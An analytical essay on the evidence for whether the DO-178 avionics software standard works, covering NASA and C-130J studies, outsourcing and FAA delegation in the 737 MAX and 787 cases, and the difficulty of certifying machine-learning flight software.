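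The program had to land a spacecraft on a planet by firing its engines, releasing its parachute and following a planned descent. NASA adapted the requirements from a simulation of its Viking missions to Mars. *An evaluation of a DO-178A software development process* (Shagnea and Hayhurst, 1991) describes a plan for three versions, called Mercury, Earth and Pluto, under DO-178A, the edition before DO-178B. The project later moved to DO-178B, and only two of the three planned teams finished because of a lack of money.

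*A Study of Software Standards Used in the Avionics Industry*, a 1994 progress report by Hayhurst, describes teams of one programmer and one verification analyst each. They expected to write 1,500 to 2,000 lines of Fortran. They reviewed the design, then the code, and then tested in four stages, from the program's 11 separate functions up to a complete landing. The tests had to cover every requirement and satisfy MC/DC, the Level A coverage criterion.

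The team recorded each error, which activity found it and what they did about it. They also kept every version of the documents and code, so a researcher could try a different technique on a program as it stood before testing and compare the faults found. The team planned to run the finished programs side by side in a simulator, which would flag any disagreement between them and any value outside its valid range. The DO-178B process would have missed any fault that appeared only at this stage.

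This was a good way to learn what kinds of error each check catches, but not whether the standard works. While the teams were still designing their programs, Hayhurst called a simple case study an inadequate experiment for judging a whole development process. If one team's reviews had caught twice as many errors as the other's, nobody could have said whether the difference came from the people or from chance.

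Both teams also followed the standard, so there was no proper comparison group. Another version did not have to follow DO-178B, but it was written to help debug the requirements and the simulator. All the versions came from one requirements document, so a mistake in it could make every program wrong in the same way, and their outputs would still agree in the simulator. The project therefore had little chance of detecting requirements faults, which have caused most of the known problems in service.

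The developers weren't typical either. Hayhurst (2008), in *Guidance and Control Software Project Data*, described them as novices whose documents contained "plenty of flaws to find". Reviewers at an experienced supplier might find more faults, or there might be fewer to find. Hayhurst (1998), in *Framework for small-scale experiments in software engineering*, presented the project as a case study, which is a fair description of evidence from two small programs.

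The paperwork was also useful for training. The Pluto version alone produced more than 1,000 pages of plans, reviews and test records, which the FAA adopted for students to audit for flaws. Real avionics records would be more instructive, but manufacturers treat them as proprietary.

### The C-130J

The other study examined software for the C-130J Hercules, a military transport made by Lockheed. Britain's Ministry of Defence was buying the aircraft and wanted extensive static analysis, in which engineers and software tools examine a program without running it. They might check that the program never uses a value before setting it, or that each path through the code meets the specification.

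Andy German, a safety engineer at the British defence company QinetiQ, published figures from this kind of work in 2003 in CrossTalk, an American journal on defence software. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code and included flight control, engine control and fuel management. German counted "anomalies" per thousand lines, and the rate varied widely. The table shows four of the six languages covered.

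| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

SPARK is a restricted form of Ada, with added notes that let a tool check the code against its intended behaviour. In both C and Ada, automatically generated code had the best result. About 1 percent of all anomalies had safety implications.

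German also compared software levels and found no significant difference between Level A and Level B. German concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis can find, so developers should do both. The result also looks like evidence that MC/DC, an expensive requirement and the only objective that Level A adds in DO-178B, achieves nothing, but German did not go that far. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels, though measuring test coverage is supposed to expose code that no test can reach.

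### Was the code finished?

Daniels led one of the teams that did the analysis, and disputes German's interpretation of it. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels objects that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification. Because of time pressure, the analysts worked while the suppliers were still developing and testing their programs.

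If the programs had not yet been tested, comparing their levels cannot show whether MC/DC helps, because developers measure MC/DC during testing. That would also explain the dead code, since nobody would yet have measured the coverage that should reveal it.

Daniels adds that the anomalies fell into about seven categories, from a defect that could destroy the aircraft to a spelling mistake in a document. That helps explain how a program could have 500 anomalies per thousand lines. By comparison, slides from the safety consultancy Adelard quote McDermid and Kelly's 2006 remark that some specialists regard about one fault per thousand lines as world class. Daniels calls it ludicrous to suppose that the worst program had been through the full process.

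*SPARK*, a brochure about the C-130J from Praxis Critical Systems, the company that sold the SPARK tools, gives a different account of the timing. According to the brochure, the analysis came after the aircraft's certification and found significant safety-critical errors in code already approved at Level A. The brochure also repeats the finding of no difference between Levels A and B.

The two accounts may partly overlap. Lloyd's Register, where Daniels worked, and Aerosystems, whose results the brochure describes, each analysed about half of the software. Daniels allows that some programs may have completed verification, but says that most had not and claims to know about both contractors' work.

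Praxis was selling SPARK, and its figures favour SPARK more than German's do. Its brochure puts SPARK's error rate at a tenth of Ada's, and Ada's at a tenth of C's. In German's table, SPARK's rate is about a sixth of Ada's average, and Ada's average ranges from a seventh of C's to roughly the same as C's. Daniels was recalling work from more than 20 years earlier and had since worked for a firm that verifies software to DO-178. But Daniels, who had also helped to develop the SPARK tools and worked for Praxis, accepts the finding in SPARK's favour.

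Daniels has not always raised the objection. Daniels's 2014 paper, which proposed testing the standard on open-source software, quotes German's result for Levels A and B without a warning about unfinished code.

Even if every program had been finished, the comparison would be weak. German gave no separate figures for the two levels. Anomaly rates among C programs alone varied forty-fold, so differences between suppliers could easily have hidden a moderate difference between levels. Static analysis also finds some problems that no test would reveal, such as a misleading comment, so a count of everything it finds is a poor measure of what testing has removed.

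### Languages or programmers?

The differences between languages are larger and less disputed, but their cause is unclear. In the 2019 discussion, the engineer Mike Ellims asked whether the SPARK code was better because of the language or because better programmers had written it. Hills (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, replied that teachers present Ada as part of engineering reliable systems and C as ordinary programming, so their programmers have different habits. Hills thought C programmers with the same training would have defect rates closer to Ada's.

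The C-130J offers some support for this view. *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (Daniels, 2014), another post to the same list, reports that the best C program was better than the average Ada program, and that only one program was in SPARK. The supplier of the worst program had never written safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The program's code didn't match its design, which didn't match the requirements.

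That program never flew on the aircraft. An FAA designee rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another supplier. It is unclear whether DO-178B's own reviews or the extra static analysis exposed its problems. Either way, the approval process kept out a supplier that wasn't ready. Some engineers at the 2014 workshop on standards credited DO-178 with this benefit, which a study that counted faults only in approved software would miss.

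### How many faults are left for the tests

The number of faults a test finds depends on how many remain when testing begins. Lockheed wrote the C-130J's mission computer software in SPARK and checked it with the SPARK tools before testing. In the brochure, Lockheed reports that even the most rigorous FAA testing found very few errors and cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. In one case, engineers found a coding error within minutes of converting the code to SPARK, after a week of testing had missed it.

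Rockwell Collins had a similar experience with a different method. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, describes how the company's engineers first built a formal model of the requirements and checked the design against it. Testing, normally the expensive stage, then went smoothly.

MC/DC tests would find almost nothing on projects like these, but a great deal in the work of the supplier whose code didn't match its design. The number of faults an objective finds therefore depends partly on the developer, and a single figure for MC/DC from one experiment will mislead anyone who applies it to a very different team. A count of test failures also misses any faults that developers avoided by writing more detailed requirements, which Rushby considers one of MC/DC's main benefits.

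Removing a check that finds nothing can still do harm. Heimdahl and colleagues point out that skilled engineers notice unrelated problems while doing routine tasks by hand, which they call "collateral validation and verification". For example, a reviewer checking the fuel software's wing-imbalance limit might notice that the sensor readings are out of date, although no step in the review calls for that. Nobody knows how many of these problems would be missed if an automated tool did the tasks instead.

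### What practitioners say

In the late 1990s the FAA was hearing complaints that approving software took too long, cost too much and included steps of little or no value. It set up a team of outside specialists, who held two public workshops in 1998. Participants at the first raised more than 200 concerns, which the team condensed into 14 issues. Three of them bear directly on whether the standard works:

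- it was unclear how effective some of the activities required by DO-178B were
- it was unclear whether DO-178B offered benefits beyond those of other accepted practices
- DO-178B did not deal adequately with the effect of software on the safety of the whole system

Because workshops attract people with grievances, the team followed up with a survey, described in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999). The questionnaire had more than 200 questions and reached over 400 software developers, aircraft manufacturers and FAA designees, of whom 300 replied. It asked separately about MC/DC, independent checking, tracing requirements, documentation and other parts of the process.

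The response was high, but the sample was not random. Nobody keeps a public list of people who work to DO-178B, so the team recruited through companies it found in workshop attendance lists, RTCA's membership and the FAA's records. It also left out companies outside the United States. Hayhurst and colleagues called their findings preliminary and said they would need more data to confirm or refute some of them.

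Heimdahl and colleagues polled people in aviation and other safety industries more than a decade later. Most thought their company's assurance standard was effective for developing critical software. Their top recommendation for improving the process was to get the requirements right. The team also reviewed standards for space, medical and other systems and found no better alternative to DO-178B. They concluded that avionics software was relatively free of errors, though expensive, and that no evidence justified a radical change.

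People who have complied with a standard for years have reasons to believe in it, and few have built similar software without it. Their opinions carry more weight when they conflict with the standard's focus. Practitioners in both studies pointed to requirements or system safety, which DO-178 largely leaves to others, and the accident record supports their view.

Heimdahl and colleagues tested one remedy, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on a flight guidance system. STPA looks for broken parts and for unsafe interactions between people, software and equipment. It found three times as many safety problems in the requirements as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. A comparison that did not involve Leveson would be more convincing, because she created STPA. The FAA study recommended trying STPA on a live aircraft project.

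### Why better data are missing

The companies that build flight software have the most useful evidence and little reason to publish it. A supplier that released its defect records would show competitors how it works and give lawyers material to use after an accident. Non-disclosure agreements also restrict what assessors can publish. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, Fusani and Lami (2014) drew on years of assessing software projects in several countries, mostly to standards for other industries, but their agreements limited them to a few words on each problem they had seen.

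Fusani and Lami also cast doubt on what the records would show. Some engineers they met wrote the required documents late, "to show to inspectors", and didn't use them in the work. Assessors interpreted the same standard in different ways. So if a researcher compared projects that followed a standard with projects that didn't, the first group would include quite different practices.

Failures in service are too rare to supply the missing evidence. Laboratory experiments can produce plenty of faults, but usually from students or novices working on small programs. Realistic experiments are expensive, and Langley could not pay for even a third team of two people. Hayhurst also found people reluctant to record their time accurately, which makes it hard to tell whether a check is worth the time it takes.

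### The studies proposed in 2014

Graydon and Holloway argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data. For their 2014 workshop, they asked for ways to plan the experiment.

Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify open-source software to Level D and another would work up from Level C to Level A. Daniels would have preferred to study the service history of real avionics, but doubted that companies would release the data, or even that such data existed.

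The experiment would be affordable, and its results would be public. It would need several teams at each level, though, because with only one, a difference between Levels D and C could come from the teams. The Level A checks could find only faults that the checks for C and B had missed, so the order of the checks would affect the results. The program would also need requirements detailed enough to test against. If the teams had to write those themselves, they might find many of the faults before the comparison began. The study would show how well the standard's checks find faults in existing software, but not whether programmers make fewer mistakes when they know the checks are coming.

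McDermid's plan to test how much doubt each level removes would face the same obstacles that limited the earlier studies, because its later stages rely on students, who are novices, and on company data, which stays private.

In *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014), Wiels, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, set out to express the claim behind DO-178 as the theorem that if software conforms to the standard, it is correct. Wiels did not expect to prove the theorem, but thought that trying to state it precisely would show what the claim depends on.

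Engineers often can't prove something about a complicated program directly, so they prove it about a simplified model. Wiels treats certification as such a model. Nobody can verify the whole program in operation, so developers verify the objectives for its requirements, design and code. A useful model has to be practical to check and raise few false alarms, and Wiels thinks DO-178 meets both conditions well. The model must also be sound, meaning that whatever passes the check is true of the real program. DO-178 is not sound, because engineers have found bugs in certified software.

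One bug is enough to disprove the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the objectives are insufficient or the developers didn't meet them thoroughly. Wiels argues that somebody would have to write out the standard's logic formally to find out which. That formal version would still leave out the regulator's judgement, planning and quality assurance, which Wiels deliberately sets aside but which may matter a great deal. It also defines correctness by the system requirements, so the 737 MAX's MCAS software would count as correct. Because a theorem is only true or false, it also can't express how many faults a standard leaves, and a regulator needs to know whether that is one per million lines or one per thousand.

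None of these studies appears to have been done. In 2019, engineers on the mailing list who were arguing about whether MC/DC removes faults were still discussing code that Daniels and others had analysed in the mid-1990s.

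## Does outsourcing weaken what the standard leaves unstated?

Nobody has run the experiments that would show what DO-178 contributes, but changes in the industry offer some indirect evidence. If most of the safety of flight software comes from the standard, the software should be about as safe whoever writes it. If much of it comes from the experience and safety culture of a few firms, software should become less safe when the work moves to firms that lack them, even if those firms produce the same documents.

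Rushby wrote in 2011 that if the safety record depends partly on factors outside the standard, some recent trends were a concern. Firms had moved a great deal of software development and checking to companies in developing countries, where Rushby saw no tradition of safety culture. The designated engineering representatives (DERs) who checked compliance there were outside consultants rather than employees. Integrators also watched their subcontractors less closely than before.

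### How a gap could open

Suppose an aircraft maker buys its fuel software from a supplier, which hires a contractor that has never worked on aircraft to do the coding and testing. The requirements specify when to open the valve between the wings, but not what to do if two sensors in the same tank disagree, because the supplier's old team would have known to ask. The contractor's programmers decide to average the two readings.

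DO-178 guards against this by requiring safety engineers to consider the effects of any requirement the developers add. But the safeguard works only if the programmers realise that averaging two sensors' readings is a safety decision and not a detail of the code.

A DER who had spent 15 years on fuel systems might notice the average and object. An outside consultant may lack the tacit knowledge to do so. The aircraft maker's engineers might also notice, but only if they look inside the supplier's design. The documents will be complete even if nobody notices.

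In the 2007 slides, Rushby blamed the loss of safety culture on buying ready-made components as well as on outsourcing. Both give the integrator "little visibility into subsystem designs", so it has to rely on whatever certification data comes with the component.

Poor visibility matters most where two systems interact. In May 2009, a Boeing 747-400 was taking off from Johannesburg when false signals that its thrust reversers had unlatched caused the slats, which add lift at the front of the wing, to retract. Newer aircraft run many functions on the same computers and network, so a fault in one firm's software has more ways to affect another firm's software.

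Rushby gives no figures for these trends and names no fault that outsourcing caused. The geographical part of his argument is the weakest, because a newcomer in any country can lack tacit knowledge. A newcomer to safety-critical software wrote the C-130J's worst program, which fits the first step of Rushby's argument. But an FAA designee rejected the program, so the later check still worked.

People often use "outsourcing" for three different practices, which put different protections at risk.

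| Practice | What it may weaken | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Buying systems from established suppliers | The integrator's knowledge of how the systems fit together | 737 MAX displays, 787 |
| Sending coding and testing to low-cost contractors | The programmers' and checkers' tacit knowledge | Contract engineers working for Boeing and its suppliers |
| Delegating approvals to the manufacturer | The checkers' independence | 737 MAX flight controls, certificates for finished aircraft |

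### A warning light and an established supplier

The 737 MAX's "AOA disagree" alert should have appeared whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. More than 80 percent of the aircraft lacked a working alert because the software tied it to an optional indicator.

In May 2019 Boeing pointed to its supplier, saying in a statement carried by ASDNews (2019) that the software "delivered to Boeing" had linked the alert to the indicator. The supplier was Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, a long-established maker of cockpit electronics. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives a longer history in which both companies made mistakes.

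| Date | What happened | Did the alert need the optional indicator? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | After a joint review, Boeing set a requirement | Yes |
| June 2014 | Collins noticed that the written requirement didn't settle the question, and asked Boeing to clarify it | Unclear |
| November 2014 | Boeing answered | No |
| January to April 2015 | Collins delivered software that followed the answer | No |
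| July 2015 | Collins fixed a different problem, and Boeing tested and accepted the fix | Yes, by accident |
| August 2017 | Boeing discovered the mistake | Yes |

The different problem was that the alert could appear alongside a flag meaning that a sensor's data was invalid. Comparing invalid data with good data is meaningless, so Boeing asked Collins to stop the two appearing together. Collins made the software check that the indicator was on the display before showing the alert. Boeing's testers confirmed that the original problem was gone, closed the report and apparently didn't notice what else had changed.

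The alert's failure to work without the indicator still counts as an implementation fault, because the requirement in force in 2015 was that it should. But the case doesn't fit Rushby's picture of an inexperienced supplier. Collins was experienced, and its own review caught the ambiguity. Boeing was also still overseeing the work, since it tested the change that caused the fault.

The case does support the idea that knowledge gets lost between companies. Boeing had changed its mind within ten months, and the person who wrote or tested the fix in 2015 may not have known about the decision of November 2014. Engineers in a single company might have remembered it, but they might also have made the same mistake, since fixes introduce faults there too.

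The supplier had no part in the most serious later failures. Boeing decided in 2017 that the alert wasn't necessary for safety and put off the repair until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a manual it produced for Lion Air in August 2018 still showed a working alert. By the time of the Lion Air crash that October, about 200 aircraft were flying without one. Boeing sent Collins revised requirements in mid-November, and the FAA certified the new software in late February, so the repair took little more than three months once Boeing asked for it.

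The House committee saw this as evidence about Boeing's culture, though it accepted that neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. If the committee was right about the culture, the weakness was at Boeing, the integrator that Rushby's argument relies on to catch its suppliers' mistakes.

### Nine dollars an hour

The best-known accusation about cheap contractors appeared in a June 2019 Bloomberg report, which the Indian news site ThePrint republished as *Boeing engineers blame cheap Indian software for 737 Max problems*. According to the report, Boeing and its subcontractors had increasingly used temporary workers who earned as little as $9 an hour, often from countries without a deep background in aerospace.

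Mark Rabin, a software engineer whom Boeing laid off in 2015, recalled that recent graduates employed by the Indian firm HCL Technologies worked in offices near Boeing Field in Seattle. They usually wrote code to Boeing's specifications, and it often took "many rounds going back and forth" to get it right. Rabin also remembered a manager telling a room of mostly senior engineers that Boeing didn't need them because its products were mature.

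Boeing said it had not relied on engineers from HCL or Cyient, another Indian contractor, for the faulty flight-control function MCAS or the "AOA disagree" alert. HCL said it had no connection with the MAX's problems. Cyient also denied that it had developed software for Boeing's flight-test equipment, according to Nearshore Americas, a trade publication on outsourcing.

These denials don't entirely settle whether contractors worked on the alert, because Boeing's statement covered only its own reliance on them. Rockwell Collins, which supplied the displays, used HCL engineers in India, Iowa and the Seattle area, and online résumés suggested that HCL staff had worked on the MAX's display software. Collins's parent company didn't respond to Bloomberg. None of this identifies who wrote the July 2015 change, but Boeing's own testers accepted it.

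MCAS is a poor example of the dangers of low-paid coding, because better-paid programmers following the same specification would have written software that behaved the same way, unless one of them had questioned the specification.

Some of the people Bloomberg quoted later qualified what they had said. In ThePrint's *Trashed*, the engineer Charles LoveJoy complained that the report had misrepresented LoveJoy's account of working with Cyient. LoveJoy's experience was with hardware, not software, and the repeated corrections were common to suppliers everywhere, including American ones. LoveJoy praised an Indian team that worked at Boeing's South Carolina plant, because its members could see the aircraft and discuss likely problems before they began designing.

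That detail supports Rushby's mechanism better than the wages do. Access to the aircraft and to people who knew it helped the team, and a company can give contractors both if it is willing to pay for them. The consultant Vance Hilderman, who had run a firm supplying contract engineers, estimated this cost. Engineers in India earned about $9 or $10 an hour, against $35 to $40 for foreign engineers on temporary visas in the United States, but Hilderman told clients that the need for supervision raised the real cost of an hour's work in India to about $80. His firm had lost work to overseas competitors, so he was not a neutral source. If his estimate is roughly right, a company can save money by outsourcing software only if it supervises less than it should.

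### The 787 and its suppliers

Boeing had long given its suppliers detailed designs to follow. For the 787, launched in 2004, it gave them high-level specifications and asked them to design more of the parts themselves. Frank McCormick, a former Boeing flight-controls software engineer, summarised Boeing's thinking as "they're the experts, you see" and called it nonsense.

Outsourcing the design of a part is a bigger step than outsourcing its code, because a supplier working from a high-level specification also writes many of the detailed requirements, where most of the known faults arise. The strategy therefore moved the work that most needs an integrator's knowledge to suppliers.

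One story shows how basic the missing knowledge can be. According to Cynthia Cole, who led the Boeing engineers' union at the time, a staff member complained in 2008 about sending drawings back to a team in Russia 18 times before the team understood that smoke detectors had to be connected to the electrical system. That requirement was probably too obvious for anybody at Boeing to write down. But Boeing's engineers did catch the mistake each time, and the union had its own reasons to object to sending work abroad.

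The 787 entered service in 2011, three years late and billions of dollars over budget, and ThePrint's article attributes the delay and the overrun partly to confusion caused by outsourcing. In a Senate Commerce Committee document about whistleblowers, a senior Boeing engineer named Bickeboeller said that neither Boeing nor the FAA had adequately dealt with warnings that suppliers were not complying with requirements on the 787. In 2022 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for finished 787s because production quality was still poor.

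This shows that coordination between companies is hard and expensive, but it is much weaker evidence about software, because the problems were delays, costs and manufacturing quality. A late aircraft may even mean that the checks worked, since somebody found the mistakes before passengers flew on it.

### Employees who approve for the regulator

Delegation, in which the regulator rather than the manufacturer hands over the work, is older than the outsourcing that worried Rushby. The Boeing employees who do the delegated work are called authorized representatives.

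After an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records, the House committee's Democratic staff concluded that the FAA's oversight of the MAX was grossly insufficient. The committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the arrangement, as Business Jet Traveler reported. Its documents show what some representatives actually did:

- In June 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might cause "greater certification and training impact". They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. A representative agreed.
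- In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. It was, and the FAA certified it that way.
- In June 2016 an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false.
- In 2017 a representative agreed to put off repairing the "AOA disagree" alert.

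Boeing told the committee that the 2013 team had in fact recommended keeping the name MCAS. The committee replied that the name was for internal use, but acknowledged that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new.

These examples complicate Rushby's worry that outside consultants know too little about a system to check it. The people involved were insiders, and two of them asked the right question about MCAS, but asking it changed nothing. Knowing the system evidently isn't enough without the time and authority to insist on a good answer, and an employee may find it hard to insist when the answer could delay the product. Consultants have a similar problem, because the company decides whether to hire them again.

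Delegation also left the FAA with a fragmented view of the design. On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a change that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. A little over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the change, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it. Boeing also never told the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, though no rule specifically required it to do so.

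Investigators who search that many pages after two crashes will find warnings that look obvious in hindsight, and representatives on other projects may have stopped bad designs without anyone hearing of it. The Senate document suggests the pressure wasn't unique to MCAS, though, since the FAA office that oversees Boeing was investigating continuing undue pressure on people doing delegated work. FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* says the agency now delegates less to manufacturers, oversees delegated work more closely, and uses independent experts more.

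### The certificates restored in 2026

In July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the delegated task of issuing airworthiness certificates. Every finished aircraft needs its own certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022.

FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September 2025 Boeing could again issue certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The following July, FAA (2026) reported that quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. Boeing could therefore issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

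This is one of the few real comparisons of delegated and undelegated checking. The design is sensible because both groups examined aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a large difference in their findings would probably have come from the checkers. However, the FAA gave no counts, and the comparison detects differences in common problems much better than in rare ones.

Suppose the FAA and Boeing each checked 200 aircraft, and one aircraft in 100 had a serious defect that a good inspector would find. The FAA would find two on average. If Boeing's staff missed half of these defects, they would find one on average, but would still have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least as many as the FAA. If half of all aircraft had a minor defect, the FAA would find about 100 and Boeing about 50, and the difference would be obvious. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing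 their results with its own.

More importantly, the decision covers finished aircraft, not designs. An airworthiness certificate comes at the end of production, when an inspector checks whether the aircraft matches the approved design. If that design lets software push the nose down based on one sensor, every aircraft that matches it will pass. The FAA approves the design, including its software, separately by issuing a type certificate, and Boeing's unit for delegated work takes part in that too. In May 2025, the FAA renewed that unit's authority for three years.

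The "AOA disagree" alert is an exception where a check on finished aircraft could have mattered for software. The FAA's acting administrator told the House committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. Boeing knew from August 2017 that the alert didn't work on most new aircraft, but it kept delivering them while it could still issue the certificates itself.

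In autumn 2026 Boeing chose Doug Ackerman, its vice president of quality and a former chief engineer for integrating the 777's systems, to lead a review of how it certifies aircraft. Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* quotes the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, as wanting help to "shape a future-state certification model", with Boeing's next airliner in mind. Speed is at least part of the motive, since Ortberg had said that Boeing needed to work better with the FAA so that future approvals would move faster (Broderick, Norris and Anselmo, *Boeing Working To Improve Certification Process, Ortberg Says*). Ackerman's integration experience should help him find problems between systems, but a faster process could give representatives even less time to insist on answers.

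### What a fair count would need

None of these cases shows how often outsourced flight software contains more faults than software written in-house. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar programs from both sources, which is hard because companies don't choose what to outsource at random. If companies send out the simplest and best-specified work, contractors' code will look good even if the contractors are less skilled. If they inspect contractors' code more closely, it will look worse because the inspectors find more of its faults.

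Comparing regions might avoid part of this problem. Hilderman estimated in 2019 that American avionics companies had moved more than 30 percent of their software engineering offshore, compared with 10 percent for European companies. If offshore work is much worse, American equipment should have had more software faults than European equipment of the same type and age. But the estimate comes from one consultant, and the comparison would still require the companies' private defect records.

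The long record is evidence against a very large effect. HCL began testing software for Rockwell Collins in India in 2000, and by 2010 it had more than 400 people there working for Rockwell Collins. Equipment from companies that outsourced had been flying for many years by 2022, when Daniels and Tudor reported that no airliner had been lost because software departed from its requirements.

This is reassuring about DO-178 as a check on code, but it is weak evidence about milder harm. Such losses were already so rare that outsourcing could have doubled the underlying risk without causing one. Less damaging faults, like the missing alert, can also remain in service for more than a year without the public knowing.

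### When the supplier knows more than the buyer

Outsourcing can also bring experience in. A company that makes cockpit displays for several aircraft makers will have seen more display faults than an aircraft maker that designs a new cockpit once a decade. For example, Collins's reviewers noticed the gap in Boeing's requirement for the alert before Boeing did.

Ready-made components can have a similar advantage. The FAA allows developers to carry the DO-178B evidence for reusable software, such as an operating system, from one aircraft project to another. Each project's engineers then have a chance to find the program's faults, and it can build up a service record on several types of aircraft, whereas a program that a company writes for itself starts without one.

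Low-cost contractors also gain experience. By 2010, HCL's staff in Chennai and Bangalore had been working on avionics for ten years. If experience is what makes software safe, a contractor should be judged by how long its team has done this work and how many of its members have stayed. Temporary workers and recent graduates are a concern on that measure, but an Indian firm with a stable team may do better than an American one that has just laid off its senior engineers.

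The buyer's experience may be harder to replace. Rick Ludtke, a flight-controls engineer whom Boeing laid off in 2017, said that years of cost-cutting and moving work elsewhere had "eroded the ability for Puget Sound designers to design". An integrator that stops designing systems may gradually lose the ability to judge other companies' designs. Its supervision would then weaken even if it kept the same number of supervisors. Excellent suppliers wouldn't make up for this, because each knows its own system and not the whole aircraft. Ludtke and Rabin had both lost their jobs, which may have affected their accounts, but this loss of judgment is plausible wherever the contractors are.

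### Examining the product more and the process less

Rushby's remedy is for certifiers to rely more on examining the software itself (its requirements, specifications and code) with the help of automated tools, and less on records of how developers produced it. This is appealing because a tool gives the same result for a program wherever its developers work and whether or not their employer has a good safety culture.

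The fault in the "AOA disagree" alert is the kind this would catch. The alert was required to appear whenever valid readings from the two sensors differed by enough for long enough, but the 2015 change made it also depend on whether the indicator was on the display. A test with valid readings 15 degrees apart, on an aircraft without the indicator, would have shown that the alert did not appear. A tool could rerun such tests automatically after every change, instead of testing only the problem that the change was meant to fix. MC/DC would also have exposed the fault, because testers would have had to show that the indicator affected the result by itself, an effect that no requirement called for.

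The tool would have been much less useful in January 2014, when Boeing's requirement did link the alert to the indicator, because it would have confirmed that the software met the requirement. Examining the product therefore works best against careless coding and testing, the harm people most often expect from cheap contractors. It works less well when a supplier or integrator has misunderstood what the aircraft needs.

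Certifiers and integrators would also need access to the product. Rushby complains that subcontracting prevents them from seeing inside the systems they buy, and a supplier may refuse to hand over its source code. The 2007 slides suggest a way to work without it, called compositional verification. Each supplier proves that its component will behave as promised as long as the rest of the aircraft meets stated conditions. The maker of the fuel computer might promise that its pumps will never draw more than a certain current if the voltage stays within limits. The maker of the electrical system might promise to keep the voltage within limits if the pumps don't exceed that current. The integrator can then check that the promises fit together without seeing either design.

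Rushby admits that this is harder for aircraft than for ordinary programs, because aircraft systems also affect each other physically. When software moves fuel between tanks, the aircraft's balance changes and the autopilot has to respond. If neither supplier included balance in its promises, their promises would fit together, but the aircraft could still be hard to control. Somebody at the integrator has to know what the promises should cover, so this method needs some of the tacit knowledge that outsourcing puts at risk.

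Process records remain useful too. Investigators could reconstruct the alert's history only because Boeing and Collins had kept their reviews, change requests and problem reports. Examining the product alone would have shown that the alert didn't work on most aircraft, but not that Boeing had changed its requirement or that its testers had accepted the faulty fix.

The remedy also would not have dealt with what happened after Boeing found the fault. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief engineer, defended the aircraft's safety to the House committee's staff by pointing to its certification: "That is the process we worked through." This is the reliance on process that Rushby wants to reduce. But by August 2017 Boeing had examined the product and knew that the alert didn't work. With a better tool, Boeing could have found the fault two years earlier, but its managers would still have had to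 decide whether to tell the airlines.

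## Machine learning, AI-written code and AI developers

The people who write outsourced software may not know what an experienced engineer would ask. With machine learning, nobody writes the rules at all. Developers give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the examples.

Suppose a fuel computer has to estimate how much fuel a tank holds while the aircraft banks and the fuel slopes away from the sensors. A programmer would write a formula to correct the readings. With machine learning, engineers would instead train a neural network on thousands of sensor readings taken at known fuel quantities. The network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. Its estimates might be better than the formula's, but no single weight corresponds to a rule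 a person would recognise.

### Why tracing and coverage stop working

Under DO-178, an inspector can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why this isn't possible with a trained network. The intended behaviour is implicit in the training examples, and people can't interpret the weights that produce it. If one weight in the fuel network is 0.8, a reviewer has no requirement to check it against, so can't tell whether it should be 0.08.

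Measuring test coverage also becomes pointless. A neural network does the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage even if a weight is badly wrong. The benefits that Rushby credits to MC/DC are therefore lost. Full coverage no longer requires thorough tests or detailed requirements, and there is no unreachable code to expose, because any unintended behaviour is spread across weights that are used every time.

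Testing just above and below a threshold doesn't work either. The network has no written threshold, so its answers could change sharply at a point nobody thought to test.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE group writing a standard for such systems describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. Bezzecchi and colleagues think this concern is misplaced, because a network responds consistently to similar inputs once training has stopped. The difficulty is predicting what it will do with inputs unlike its training examples. If the fuel network has seen only gentle turns, it will still produce a figure in a steep one, and that figure may not look suspicious even if it is wrong.

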